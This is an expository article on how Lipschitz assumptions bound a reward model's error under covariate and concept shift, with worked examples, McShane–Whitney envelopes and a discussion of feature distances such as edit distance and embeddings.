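# How Lipschitz assumptions bound a reward model's error under distribution shift

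## Reward models, distribution shift and Lipschitz constants

A reward model is a learned function that scores outcomes, with higher scores for better ones. People build one when they cannot write the scoring rule by hand, or when the real score arrives too late to be useful. A hotel wants to predict the revenue from a room price before it knows about cancellations, which can come up to two weeks after the booking. A chatbot developer wants to know how good a reply is without asking a person every time. In both cases, somebody collects examples with scores or judgements, fits a function m to them, and uses m in place of the true reward, r. The function m is the reward model. The difference e = m − r is the error function, and almost everything below is about how large it can get.

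The scores are usually used to train a policy, the rule or model that chooses actions or responses, such as the hotel's pricing rule or the chatbot itself. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy until its choices score well. This works only if m is close to r on the choices the policy makes, which may be quite unlike the examples used to train m. One way to bound the error is to assume that both m and r change at a limited rate, which is called a Lipschitz condition.

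### Training on ratings and on comparisons

The direct way to fit m is regression. Each example pairs an input with an observed reward, and training minimizes the average squared difference between m's output and that reward. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, mention human ratings, scores from automatic verifiers and value estimates from search as rewards of this kind.

Often there is no number to regress on. A rater who could not say whether a reply deserves 7.3 or 8.1 may still be sure that it beats the other one, as Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, points out. The standard way to use such choices is the Bradley–Terry model. For a prompt x and two responses y₁ and y₂, it sets the probability that the rater prefers y₁ at

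σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a gap of 2 gives about 0.88. Training then adjusts m to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

That formula depends only on the difference between the two replies' rewards, so scores of 1 and 3 predict the same choices as scores of 101 and 103. More generally, adding to r any function c(x) of the prompt alone doesn't change the predictions, because c(x) cancels in the subtraction. Comparisons therefore determine the reward only up to a constant for each prompt.

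Adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores doesn't change which reply scores highest, but it can affect comparisons between replies to different prompts. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) pooled replies to many prompts and kept the 30 percent with the highest scores. They trained one model to match each prompt's average human rating and a second model in the same way but without that target. At the larger of two model sizes, the second model was slightly better at ranking replies to the same prompt (76.1 against 75.3 percent of pairs), but the replies it selected had a mean rating 0.118 points lower on a scale from 0 to 4.

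The free constant is a more basic problem for an error bound, because |m − r| at a single input is meaningless until the constant is fixed. One fix is to subtract from each function its average over a reference set of responses to the same prompt, which is how Lee and colleagues measure error. Everything that follows assumes that ratings, or some such convention, have fixed the constant.

### Why the inputs change

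Distribution shift can occur when a reward model encounters new inputs in its environment. According to *GIFT* (2026), a robot's reward function trained on demonstrations with a paintbrush may give arbitrary values to scenes with modelling clay, even when the two objects serve the same purpose in the task.

Optimisation also causes distribution shift. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, describe the usual arrangement for language models. Raters compare responses from earlier policies, and developers then use the resulting reward model to score the current policy's responses. The new prompts may come from a different population, or the policy may answer the same prompts differently. The responses would change even if developers kept the prompts fixed, because training is meant to alter them.

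So far only the inputs have changed, while the true reward function has stayed the same. This is called covariate shift. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026), for example, an agent had to stay on a grey road and off green grass. When both colours changed at once, people still wanted the agent to stay on the road, but the reward model could no longer guide it reliably, most likely because training had tied the reward to the colours.

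A change in the expected reward for the same input is a different kind of shift, which many papers call concept shift. In *Choice-Model-Assisted Q-learning for Delayed-Feedback Revenue Management*, Shen and Jaillet (2026) calibrated a hotel simulator on 61,619 bookings. In some runs, they multiplied the demand intercept, which sets how willing customers are to book at all, by factors from 0.5 to 1.5. The same customer facing the same prices then books with a different probability, so the same input yields a different expected revenue.

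The distinction matters because the bound compares m with one fixed r. If r also changes, the size of that change must be added to the bound, and no measure of the distance between inputs limits it.

In practice, the effect of new prompts can be hard to tell apart from the effect of raters with different standards. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) covers reward models that strong networks learn from weak preference labels. These models can appear successful on data like their training data but fail to transfer to other preference datasets. A new dataset brings new prompts and may also bring raters with different standards, and a bad score alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

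### The Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number L such that

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L · (distance between x and y)

for every pair of points x and y in the region under study. It is a speed limit. If L is 2 and two inputs lie 0.1 apart, the outputs differ by at most 0.2.

A straight line of slope 2 has Lipschitz constant 2, because its outputs always differ by exactly twice the distance between the inputs. For the curve x², the difference between x² and y² equals (x + y) times the difference between x and y, so x + y takes the place of the slope. On the interval from 0 to 1, x + y never exceeds 2 but gets arbitrarily close to it as both points approach 1, so the constant is 2. On the interval from 0 to 1.5, the same argument gives 3. The curve has no Lipschitz constant on the entire real line, because it gets steeper without limit.

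A Lipschitz constant depends on the region over which it is computed. A constant computed over the region containing the training data may be too small for the region containing the test inputs, and the bound requires one that holds across both.

A step function has no Lipschitz constant on any interval around the step, however short. Let f be 0 below 0.5 and 1 from 0.5 up. The points 0.499 and 0.5 are 0.001 apart and their outputs differ by 1, so L must be at least 1,000. Closer pairs require a larger L, without limit. True rewards can have this shape. A checker that gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail produces a step wherever an input can change continuously from failing to passing.

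Let L_m, L_r and L_e be the Lipschitz constants of the reward model, the true reward and the error function. Comparison training doesn't stop the free constant c(x) from jumping between two nearly identical prompts, and such a jump directly increases L_m.

### Features, support and training error

The definition needs a distance between inputs, but two hotel customers or two chatbot replies have no obvious distance between them. A feature map, φ, turns each input (a state and an action, or a prompt and a response) into a vector of numbers, and the distance between two inputs is then the distance between their vectors. Shen and Jaillet describe a customer by twelve numbers, including the days left until arrival, the booking channel and the loyalty tier, and add prices to these. For a language model, the vector might be the activations in one of the network's late layers. From here on, m and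 r are functions of the feature vector. This assumes that two inputs with the same features have the same true reward.

The support of a distribution is the set of inputs that it can produce. More exactly, a point belongs to the support if every open region around it has positive probability (Chen and Xia, 2026, *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*). The support of a uniform distribution from 0 to 1 is that interval, while the support of a bell curve is the entire real line.

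Chen and Xia show that the training distribution does not determine the rule linking inputs to labels outside its support. When test inputs fall there, the usual measures of concept shift, which average the difference between the old rule and the new one, have no definite value. The training data therefore can't be used to determine whether the reward has changed for those inputs. Calling this case covariate shift assumes that the same reward function r applies inside and outside the support.

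The feature shift, δ, measures how far the test data is from the training data. Each test feature vector is some distance from the nearest vector in the training support, and δ is the largest of these distances.

Training error can be defined in two ways, which can give very different values. The uniform training error, ε, is the largest absolute error of m anywhere in the training region. The average training error is the mean of the absolute or squared error over the training distribution. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and the training distribution has 1,000 equally likely inputs. If m is off by 0.01 on 999 of them and by 0.9 on the other, the average absolute error is about 0.011, but the uniform error is 0.9.

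Lukas, in a summary of a 2025 conference paper on reward learning written with Leon Lang, Joar Skalse and others, imagines a chatbot giving a harmful answer in which a cat emoji replaces every space. Hardly any training data look like that, so a reward model could score such an answer highly with little effect on its average error, which is what regression reduces. When the data consist of comparisons, developers typically cannot even observe this average, a point Tang and colleagues make about the mean squared error.

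Choosing a larger training region can reduce δ but increase ε. Zhao remarks that language models usually give every token a nonzero probability, though the probability of a whole sequence can be extremely small. The support of such a model, read literally, therefore contains nearly every possible response. Using it as the training region doesn't improve the bound, because δ drops to about zero but ε becomes the worst error over nearly all possible responses.

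### The bound and the questions it raises

Shen and Jaillet state the bound in the supplement to their hotel paper. In words: at any test input, the error of the reward model is at most its worst error on the training region, plus the feature shift multiplied by the sum of the two Lipschitz constants. In symbols:

|m − r| ≤ ε + (L_m + L_r)δ.

The proof takes a few lines and uses nothing deeper than the triangle inequality.

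Suppose the true reward is the earlier curve, r(x) = x², the reward model is the straight line m(x) = x, and the training inputs lie between 0 and 1. The largest error on this range is at x = 0.5, so ε is 0.25. The model's Lipschitz constant, L_m, is 1. If the test inputs reach 1.2, they are at most δ = 0.2 from the training range, and the true reward's Lipschitz constant, L_r, is 2.4. The bound is then 0.25 + 3.4 × 0.2 = 0.93, while the actual error at 1.2 is 0.24. The bound is rather pessimistic, but it still rules out some errors, since rewards on this range go up to 1.44.

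If the test inputs reach 1.5, then δ is 0.5, L_r is 3, and the bound is 0.25 + 4 × 0.5 = 2.25. But 2.25 is also the highest reward on the interval, and two functions that both stay between 0 and 2.25 can never differ by more than that. Such a bound is called vacuous because it is true but rules out no possible error. The actual error at 1.5 is 0.75, so a vacuous bound does not mean that the model is bad.

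If rewards and model outputs both lie between 0 and some maximum R_max, the bound is informative only while δ stays below (R_max − ε)/(L_m + L_r). Whether any real reward model meets that condition depends on δ, ε, L_m and L_r, none of which is easy to obtain.

δ depends on the feature map and even on the units. For example, recording the time until arrival in hours instead of days makes distances along that axis 24 times larger. It is also unclear how many examples are needed to give every test input a close neighbour, especially when the vectors have thousands of entries. L_m can be estimated by examining the reward model, although a safe estimate for a large network may be enormous. L_r can't be estimated this way because nobody has written down the true reward function, which is why a reward model is needed. ε is a worst-case error over a whole region, whereas training yields an average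 over a sample. It is an open question whether a bound could start from the average instead.

A bound on the error at each input does not by itself show how much true reward a hotel or a chatbot developer loses by choosing a policy based on its scores under m.

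## Deriving the bound with the triangle inequality

By the triangle inequality, the absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values of its terms. To derive the error bound, we split the error into suitable terms and apply the inequality once.

The whole derivation uses one example, in which the true reward is again r(x) = x² and the training inputs again fill the interval from 0 to 1. The reward model is now m(x) = x − 1/8. Lowering the earlier line by 1/8 halves its largest error on the interval to ε = 0.125, the smallest possible for a straight line. At the test input x = 1.5, the model predicts 1.375 and the true reward is 2.25, so the absolute error is 0.875.

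### From the test point to the nearest training point

Let φ be the feature vector of a test input and φ′ the nearest feature vector in the training region. By the definition of δ, the two are at most δ apart. Now subtract m(φ′) and add it back, and do the same with r(φ′):

m(φ) − r(φ) = [m(φ) − m(φ′)] + [m(φ′) − r(φ′)] + [r(φ′) − r(φ)].

The inserted terms cancel, so this holds for any two functions whatever. By the triangle inequality, the error at φ is at most the sum of the absolute values of the three brackets, and each bracket has its own limit:

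- |m(φ) − m(φ′)| ≤ L_m δ, because the model changes by at most L_m per unit of distance.
- |m(φ′) − r(φ′)| ≤ ε, because φ′ lies in the training region and ε is the largest error there.
- |r(φ′) − r(φ)| ≤ L_r δ, because the true reward changes by at most L_r per unit of distance.

Adding the three bounds gives |m(φ) − r(φ)| ≤ ε + (L_m + L_r)δ, which completes Shen and Jaillet's proof.

In the example, the nearest training point to 1.5 is 1, so δ is 0.5. On the interval from 0 to 1.5, L_m is 1 and L_r is 3.

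| Difference | Actual value | Limit on its size |
|---|---|---|
| m(1.5) − m(1) | 0.5 | L_m δ = 0.5 |
| m(1) − r(1) | −0.125 | ε = 0.125 |
| r(1) − r(1.5) | −1.25 | L_r δ = 1.5 |
| Sum | −0.875 | 2.125 |

The bound exceeds the actual error by 1.25. The model and the true reward both rise between 1 and 1.5, so the model's rise of 0.5 offsets part of the reward's rise. The triangle inequality adds this 0.5 instead of subtracting it, which accounts for 1.0 of the excess. The other 0.25 arises because L_r is the steepest slope of r, which r reaches only at the end of the interval.

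The proof does not require m and r to be rewards. In *Learning Lipschitz Feedback Policies from Expert Demonstrations*, Al Makdah, Krishnan and Pasqualetti (2021) derive the same expression for a controller trained to imitate an expert, with the expert's policy in place of r. They cap the controller's Lipschitz constant and note that a higher cap allows a closer fit to the demonstrations, which lowers ε, but also increases the distance term. In one of their experiments, a simulated vehicle follows a reference path, and the expert's policy has a Lipschitz constant of 0.51. The learned controller matched the expert exactly with a cap of 1 but could not with a cap of 0.1. For the exact match, using the cap as the controller's Lipschitz constant gives a bound of 1.51δ, although the actual error is zero.

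Because of this trade-off, the bound can be a bad guide to which model to use. The flat model m(x) = 0.5 has L_m = 0 and ε = 0.5, so replacing the sloping line with it lowers the bound at 1.5 from 2.125 to 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. This is the smallest bound of any straight line at this test point, but the flat model's actual error there is 1.75, twice that of the sloping line.

### Bounding the error function directly

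The loss from ignoring signs disappears if e = m − r is treated as a single function with its own Lipschitz constant, L_e. Write d(φ, φᵢ) for the distance from the test vector to some training vector φᵢ. Moving from φᵢ to φ changes e by at most L_e d(φ, φᵢ), so |e(φ)| ≤ |e(φᵢ)| + L_e d(φ, φᵢ). This is true for every training vector, and the smallest of the resulting limits is therefore also a limit:

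|e(φ)| ≤ min over i of { |e(φᵢ)| + L_e d(φ, φᵢ) }.

This bound is never worse than the three-term one. Using the nearest training point gives at most ε + L_e δ, and L_e is at most L_m + L_r, because

|e(x) − e(y)| ≤ |m(x) − m(y)| + |r(x) − r(y)|.

L_e reaches that sum only if m and r change at their fastest in opposite directions in the same place. If m equals r plus a constant, L_e is zero, however steep the two functions are.

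In the example, e(x) = x − 1/8 − x². Its slope, 1 − 2x, falls from 1 at x = 0 to −2 at x = 1.5, so L_e is 2. The bound becomes 0.125 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.125, a little over half of the three-term bound.

Taking the minimum helps when the model fits the nearest training point badly. Suppose L_e is 1 and a test point has two neighbours in the training set. The model is off by 0.2 at the neighbour 0.1 away and by 0.02 at the neighbour 0.15 away. The bound is 0.3 using the nearer neighbour and 0.17 using the farther one.

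Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, apply the error-function form to a learned function that predicts how a robot will move. They drop the training points where the model's error is unusually large before computing a single bound for a whole region. This lowers the largest training error but shrinks the region. Taking the minimum in the formula above involves a similar choice, made separately for each test point and with no threshold to set.

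Like any constant in these bounds, L_e must hold all the way out to the test point, but the obvious place to measure it is among the training points, where both m and r are known. On the interval from 0 to 1, the slope of e stays between −1 and 1, so the measured constant is 1. The formula then gives a bound of 0.125 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.625, which is false because the actual error is 0.875. More data between 0 and 1 would not reveal the mistake, because a constant of 1 is correct on that interval.

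Knuth and colleagues illustrate their bound with a one-dimensional model on the interval from −1 to 2. The largest training error is 0.1161, no point is more than 0.3633 from a training point, and L_e is 0.1919, so the error is at most about 0.186 everywhere on the interval. They note that L_e can be larger outside the interval. They therefore estimate L_e from samples of the real dynamics across a chosen region and plan only paths that keep the robot inside that region. For a reward model, this would mean also collecting true rewards around the test inputs and keeping the policy within the sampled region.

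### What the labels imply about the true reward

Anyone who has the test input can run the reward model on it, so m(φ) is known and only r is unknown at the test point. At 1.5, the model returns 1.375. The three-term proof uses L_m δ to bound the difference between m(1.5) and m(1), even though subtraction would give that difference exactly.

So what do the training data imply about r there? Assume for now that the labels are exact, so that r(φᵢ) is known at every training point. If r has Lipschitz constant L_r, each label confines r(φ) to an interval: it can be no higher than r(φᵢ) + L_r d(φ, φᵢ) and no lower than r(φᵢ) − L_r d(φ, φᵢ). All these restrictions hold at once, which leaves r(φ) between

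l(φ) = max over i of { r(φᵢ) − L_r d(φ, φᵢ) } and

u(φ) = min over i of { r(φᵢ) + L_r d(φ, φᵢ) }.

These are the McShane–Whitney envelopes, which date from the 1930s. Both pass through every label and obey the limit L_r, and every other function that meets both conditions lies between them. Gutev (2024) gives the full theorem in *On real-valued functions of Lipschitz type*.

Moving φ changes each quantity r(φᵢ) + L_r d(φ, φᵢ) by at most L_r times the distance moved, so their minimum, u, also changes by at most that much. The same reasoning shows that l obeys the limit L_r. At a training point, the point's own label is a candidate for both the minimum and the maximum. Because r obeys the same limit, no other label gives a smaller upper bound or a larger lower bound there, so both envelopes equal the label. Either envelope could therefore be the true reward, and the interval between them can't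 be narrowed without knowing more about r.

In the example, the label at 1 is the most informative one for the test point 1.5. It gives u(1.5) = 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5 and l(1.5) = 1 − 3 × 0.5 = −0.5, and the true reward of 2.25 lies between them. Since the model predicts 1.375, its error can be at most 1.875, which it would reach if the true reward were −0.5. This limit is tighter than 2.125 and does not depend on L_m, so it would be the same for any model that predicts 1.375 at this input, even a neural network with millions of parameters.

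Knowing the range of possible rewards can narrow the interval further. Gutev shows that cutting both envelopes off at the ends of a known range and averaging them gives a function that still fits the labels, satisfies the Lipschitz bound L_r and stays within the range. At 1.5, if rewards are known to lie between 0 and 2.25, the envelopes add no information, because their interval of −0.5 to 2.5 covers that entire range. At 1.2, the same constant of 3 limits rewards to between 0.4 and 1.6, so the labels rule out part of the range.

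The envelopes have the same weakness as L_e. The steepest slope of x² between 0 and 1 is 2, so the labels are consistent with L_r = 2. With that value, the envelopes at 1.5 are 0 and 2, but the true reward there is 2.25. Exact labels can show that a proposed L_r is too small, if two of them differ by more than it allows, but not that it is large enough beyond the training region, and finding a trustworthy value is a separate problem.

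The error-function form gave 1.125, while the envelopes allow an error of 1.875, because the two rest on different assumptions about r. The model has slope 1, so if m − r has a slope between −2 and 2, r must have a slope between −1 and 3. L_r = 3 alone would also allow r to fall at a rate of 3. Ruling out falls steeper than 1 raises the lowest possible reward at 1.5 from −0.5 to 0.5. A limit on the slope of e is therefore an assumption about r, stated relative to the known function m.

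### The best guarantee available

The midpoint between the envelopes is the natural cautious prediction. With exact labels, its error is at most L_r δ, and no other method of predicting r from the same data can guarantee a smaller error.

For the first claim, r(φ) lies between l(φ) and u(φ), so their midpoint differs from r(φ) by at most half the gap between l(φ) and u(φ). The nearest training point φ′ alone ensures that u(φ) ≤ r(φ′) + L_r δ and l(φ) ≥ r(φ′) − L_r δ, so half the gap is at most L_r δ.

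For the second, suppose every training label is zero. The true reward could then be L_r times the distance to the nearest training point. This function is zero at every training point, and it obeys the Lipschitz limit because a point's distance to a set can't change by more than the distance the point moves. Its negative also meets both conditions. At a test point a distance δ from the nearest training point, the two rewards are L_r δ and −L_r δ. The training data are the same in both cases, so a predictor must give the same answer, p. The two rewards are 2L_r δ apart, so p is at least L_r δ away from one of them. Krieg and Ullrich (2026), in *Approximation of Functions*, use this argument for functions of one variable and call such a function a fooling function. The argument works for any distance metric on feature vectors.

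Krieg and Ullrich point out that all-zero labels are the least informative possible. Other labels can narrow the range of possible rewards much further. If L_r is 3 and the labels at 0 and 1 are 0 and 3, the reward must increase at the maximum rate over the whole interval, so its value at every point in between is certain. Foucart (2025), in *Learning the Maximum of a Hölder Function from Inexact Data*, shows that for any labels, the smallest error that can be guaranteed at a point is half the gap between the envelopes there. Krieg and Ullrich add that a predictor which fits the labels and obeys the Lipschitz limit has a worst-case error at most twice the optimum, because both it and the true reward lie between the envelopes.

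A prediction with a smaller guaranteed error bound can still have a larger actual error. At 1.5, the midpoint is 1, and its error is guaranteed to be at most 1.5, compared with 1.875 for the line. But its actual error is 1.25, compared with 0.875 for the line. The line does better because it keeps rising past 1, as x² does. If the reward had peaked at 1 and then dropped, the line would have done worse than the midpoint. The labels between 0 and 1 are consistent with both cases, so the guarantee has to cover both.

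Foucart's results also cover labels with errors of known maximum size. If the original labels are lost and only the model and its ε remain, the model's output at each training point can serve as a label with an error of at most ε. By Foucart's theorem, the smallest error that can be guaranteed from such labels at a distance δ is ε + L_r δ. Copying the model's output at the nearest training point achieves this guarantee. The three-term bound is larger by L_m δ.

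Using m(1) as the prediction for 1.5 guarantees an error of at most 0.125 + 1.5 = 1.625, compared with 2.125 for m(1.5). But m(1) is 0.875, which has an actual error of 1.375, so the model's own prediction, m(1.5), is again closer to the truth.

The guarantee comes from the assumption about r. Without a limit on how fast r changes, no property of m constrains the reward at a new input. The limit confines r(φ) to an interval, and running the model shows where its prediction falls relative to that interval. L_m is useful only for a bound stated before anyone sees the test points. For example, a hotel that wants to know in advance how far off its model might be on next season's bookings can't yet run the model on them, but L_m limits how far the model's outputs could drift.

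Shen and Jaillet compare the three-term bound for their hotel model with a learner that has no explicit structure, whose error on new inputs could be as large as the maximum reward, R_max. That is correct for the learner's raw output, which can fall anywhere in the range. But they assume the true reward is Lipschitz, and anyone who assumes this can also clip a neural network's output to the envelopes. With exact labels, the clipped output is never off by more than 2L_r δ, so a guarantee that shrinks with δ doesn't require structure in the model.

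A model can still improve the guarantee, but only if we know that its error e = m − r changes more slowly than r. The optimality argument applies to e as well as to r, so if we know L_e, we can draw envelopes around the model's errors at the training points and use their midpoint to correct its prediction. In the example, this moves the prediction from 1.375 to 1.5 and lowers the guaranteed error to L_e δ = 1, compared with 1.5 for the labels alone.

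Real labels are rarely exact, and their errors often have no known maximum. People who rate chatbot replies disagree with each other and sometimes with themselves. Hong, Ghoukasian and Kratsios (2026) explain in *A Closed-Form Formula for Consistent Lipschitz Regression on Metric Spaces* that it is a mistake to run the envelopes through such labels. A function that passes through every label is wrong at each training point by exactly the noise in that label. If the noise is normally distributed, the largest of these errors grows without limit as data accumulate. With a thousand labels, it is usually more than three standard deviations.

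Hong and colleagues avoid this problem by averaging labels first. They split the data in two, use one part as reference points, and give each reference point the average of nearby labels from the other part. Then they take the midpoint of the envelopes. For a reward with L_r = 1 and a target accuracy of 0.1, they average 100 labels from within a distance of 0.05 of each reference point. With high probability, the error is then at most 0.1 times a factor that grows slowly with the number of reference points, at every input simultaneously. They also show that, for inputs in a box with a suitable distance, a neural network with weights set by formula can compute the resulting function exactly without training, so a network built this way has the same guarantee.

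### When the reward itself changes

With a changed reward, there are two functions to keep apart: the old reward, r_old, which produced the training labels, and the new one, r_new, which applies at the test point. One more use of the triangle inequality covers this case:

|m(φ) − r_new(φ)| ≤ |m(φ) − r_old(φ)| + |r_old(φ) − r_new(φ)|.

The earlier bound limits the error with respect to the old reward. Let Δ be the largest gap between the old and new rewards at any test input. Then

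|m(φ) − r_new(φ)| ≤ ε + (L_m + L_r)δ + Δ,

where ε and L_r belong to the old reward.

If every reward in the example rises by a fifth, so that r_new(x) = 1.2x², the gap at 1.5 is 0.45. The bound rises from 2.125 to 2.575, and the actual error rises from 0.875 to 1.325. If every reward falls by a fifth instead, the gap and the bound are the same as for the increase, but the actual error falls to 0.425 because the model's prediction was too low to begin with. The bound is no smaller in this case because it has to allow for a change in the unfavourable direction.

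Δ is hard to estimate in practice because it concerns rewards at test inputs, which may have no labels of either kind. A second derivation avoids this by going back to the nearest training point first and switching from the old reward to the new one there. The gap then only has to be measured on the training region, and L_r becomes the constant of the new reward. If rewards have fallen by a fifth, the largest gap between 0 and 1 is 0.2 and the new constant is 2.4, so the bound is 0.125 + 0.2 + (1 + 2.4) × 0.5 = 2.025. If they have risen by a fifth, the new constant is 3.6 and the bound is 2.625, slightly worse than with Δ. In either case, a developer can estimate the gap on the training region by asking today's raters to rescore a sample of the old examples. However, the sample could miss the largest gap, and the new constant still has to hold all the way out to the test inputs.

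Shen and Jaillet's bound requires, among other conditions, structural stability, meaning that the mathematical form of the choice model remains valid under the shift. Structural stability doesn't make Δ small. For example, the functions x² and 1.2x² have the same form but differ by 0.45 at x = 1.5.

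## What the feature distance measures and how data covers it

Every bound so far multiplies a Lipschitz constant by a distance, which depends on the feature map and on how we measure the gap between two feature vectors. The data don't determine either choice. A poor choice of either can make the bound useless, or false if someone guesses the value of L_r.

### Units and missing features

Multiplying every feature by 10 makes all distances ten times larger and all Lipschitz constants ten times smaller, so their product stays the same. Rescaling a single feature can change the product. Suppose the true reward rises by 1 per unit of feature a and doesn't depend on feature b. The only training point is 0.1 away from the test point along a and 3 away along b. The straight-line distance δ is about 3.0 and the true reward's Lipschitz constant L_r is 1, so L_r δ is about 3.0. If we record b in units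 100 times larger, the distance along b becomes 0.03. L_r is still 1, but δ and L_r δ both fall to about 0.104.

Both bounds are true, and the second is far more useful. A good distance gives little weight to features that barely affect the reward, but identifying those features requires some knowledge of r.

Dropping b altogether would lower δ a little further, to 0.1. Dropping a would make the Lipschitz condition impossible to satisfy, because two inputs that differ only in a would have the same feature vector but different true rewards. The condition requires inputs with the same feature vector to have equal rewards, however large L_r is. A hotel that left the booking channel out of its twelve customer features could have this problem if two otherwise identical customers bring in different revenue because one of them books through an agency that takes a commission. Squeezing a feature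 instead of dropping it increases L_r but keeps it finite.

δ also shrinks, because without the missing feature, unfamiliar inputs look closer to the training data. This is dangerous because anyone who keeps using an old, finite value of L_r gets a small bound that may be false.

### Feature collapse

A neural network that learns its own features can lose one without anyone deciding to drop it. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) uses the term feature collapse for a network that maps inputs unlike the training data to the same features as training inputs. In the paper's illustration, a network learns to separate two clusters of points in a plane and squeezes the whole plane onto a line. Position along that line is enough to tell the clusters apart, but a marked point far from both clusters lands on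 top of one of them.

Ordinary testing may not reveal collapse. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) compares networks that perform equally well on a toy problem, so test accuracy alone can't show which one has collapsed.

The usual remedy is to make the feature map roughly preserve distances. A map φ is bi-Lipschitz if there are positive constants c and C such that, for all inputs x and y,

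c · d(x, y) ≤ ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ C · d(x, y),

where d is a distance between the raw inputs. The lower limit rules out collapse, because different inputs must get different features. It also keeps L_r finite. If the true reward changes by at most K per unit of input distance, then it changes by at most K/c per unit of feature distance.

One way to build such a map is to add a correction to the input, φ(x) = x + g(x), and keep the Lipschitz constant of g at some k below 1. The correction can then change the distance between two inputs by at most a fraction k, so c is at least 1 − k and C is at most 1 + k. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) explains this guarantee. It also notes that most researchers get better results with a constant above 1, where the guarantee no longer applies, and that image networks usually contain downsampling layers, which discard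 part of the signal and so bring collapse back.

Even so, the constraint seems to help. Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained models on CIFAR-10 images and tested whether they were more uncertain about pictures of house numbers (SVHN). For one method, the chance of ranking a random unfamiliar image as more uncertain than a random familiar one was 0.498 without the constraint, which is about chance level, and 0.959 with it. For another method, it rose from 0.876 to 0.958. The constrained and unconstrained models also had different architectures, so the constraint may not explain all of the improvement. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) attributes most of the benefit to residual connections, the "x +" part of the formula. It also reports that a different remedy, training the network to reconstruct its input, did not prevent collapse.

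Feature distances are at most C times input distances, so the best general limit on L_r δ in feature space is (K/c) · C times the input distance. Since C ≥ c, this is never smaller than K times the input distance, a bound we could have used without the feature map. A bi-Lipschitz map preserves whatever input distance we chose, with some distortion. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) similarly points out that the constraint presupposes a fixed distance measure, which can be hard to choose for high-dimensional data.

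### Counting edits

Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is an obvious candidate for the feature distance between two texts. It is the smallest number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the usual Lipschitz constants for vectors don't directly apply to text, and presents edit distance as a principled basis for defining constants that do.

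L_m can even be computed this way for some networks. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) does so for convolutional text classifiers by multiplying together a limit for each layer. If the top class leads by 2.5 points and one edit can change the lead by at most 1, two edits cannot change the classification. On a dataset of news articles, the paper's classifier was correct and provably stayed correct under any single edit for 38.8 percent of the test texts, and under any two edits for 13.9 percent.

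Edit distance makes L_r too large for the bound to be useful. "It is now safe to enter the tank" and "It is not safe to enter the tank" differ by one character. If the tank is full of gas, one reply should get the top score and the other the bottom score, so a single edit can change the reward by its whole range, R_max. L_r must therefore be at least R_max per edit. No pair can require a larger value, since different texts are at least one edit apart, so L_r is exactly R_max per edit. For any reply that isn't in the training data, δ is at least 1, so L_r δ is at least R_max and the bound is vacuous.

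Counting edits in words instead of characters doesn't help, because inserting "not" is then one edit. Forcing the reward model to be smooth doesn't help either. If its score can change by at most a tenth of R_max per edit, it must be wrong by at least 0.45 R_max on one of the two replies about the tank, because their true rewards differ by R_max. A topic classifier doesn't have this problem, because one edit rarely changes what a news article is about.

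Edit distance can also be too large, since two replies with the same meaning can be hundreds of edits apart. An ideal distance would be small between paraphrases and large between replies that contradict each other.

### Distance between embeddings

An embedding is a vector that a trained network computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings are supposed to get similar vectors. Negation is a hard test of this. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) compares a sentence about polar bear DNA with its negation and with another sentence that should be much more similar to it. Most general-purpose text embeddings don't show the expected difference in similarity. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) finds the same weakness in two models that embed descriptions of sounds. Both models placed a negated description at least as close to its affirmative version as to a paraphrase of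 itself. In one of them, negating a concept moved the embedding only 12 percent as far as replacing the concept did.

*Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) finds that, in a model that links text and images, the word "not" still moves the text embedding by 31 percent of its length, in a fairly consistent direction. The two texts therefore have different embeddings, so L_r can be finite.

But a finite L_r can still be too large for the bound to be useful. Take embeddings of length 1 and suppose that a shift of 0.31 can change a reply's reward by the full range, R_max. L_r is then at least R_max/0.31, and the bound is vacuous once δ reaches 0.31. More generally, if some good reply and some worthless one are s apart, the bound is vacuous for test inputs at a distance of s or more from the training data. The figure of 0.31 comes from short phrases, and one "not" in a 500-word reply probably moves its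 embedding much less.

A reward model's own features might do better, since training shapes them to predict preferences. In *When Distance Distracts*, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) measured the distance between the better and the worse reply in the last layer before a reward model's linear output layer, whose weights determine L_m. On the benchmark RewardBench, the two replies were closest in reasoning pairs and much farther apart in chat and safety pairs. The replies in a reasoning pair may be nearly identical pieces of code, one with a fatal mistake, while in a safety pair one reply may refuse a harmful request and the other comply.

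Xie and colleagues also explain why training does little to correct this. For a given prediction error, the size of the update from a pair of replies grows with the distance between them, so the model learns least from close pairs. Dividing each pair's training signal by that distance raised accuracy on reasoning pairs from 75.4 to 80.7 percent for one model and from 71.7 to 76.9 percent for another. The first model stayed at 75.4 percent when cosine similarity replaced straight-line distance, so the choice of distance mattered here too. A model can distinguish close replies if its output changes steeply between them, but if the true reward also changes steeply there, L_r is large.

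Replies can also differ in ways that shouldn't matter. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes edits that preserve a reply's meaning but flip the reward model's preference. Such edits change m but presumably not r.

### Outliers inside a reward model

Even if no distance gives a useful bound, a large distance might still be a sign that a score is unreliable. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed test of this idea. Its reward model, InfoRM, compresses each response into a vector of 128 or 256 numbers before scoring it. Training favours vectors that predict human preferences and penalises any other information they contain about the response.

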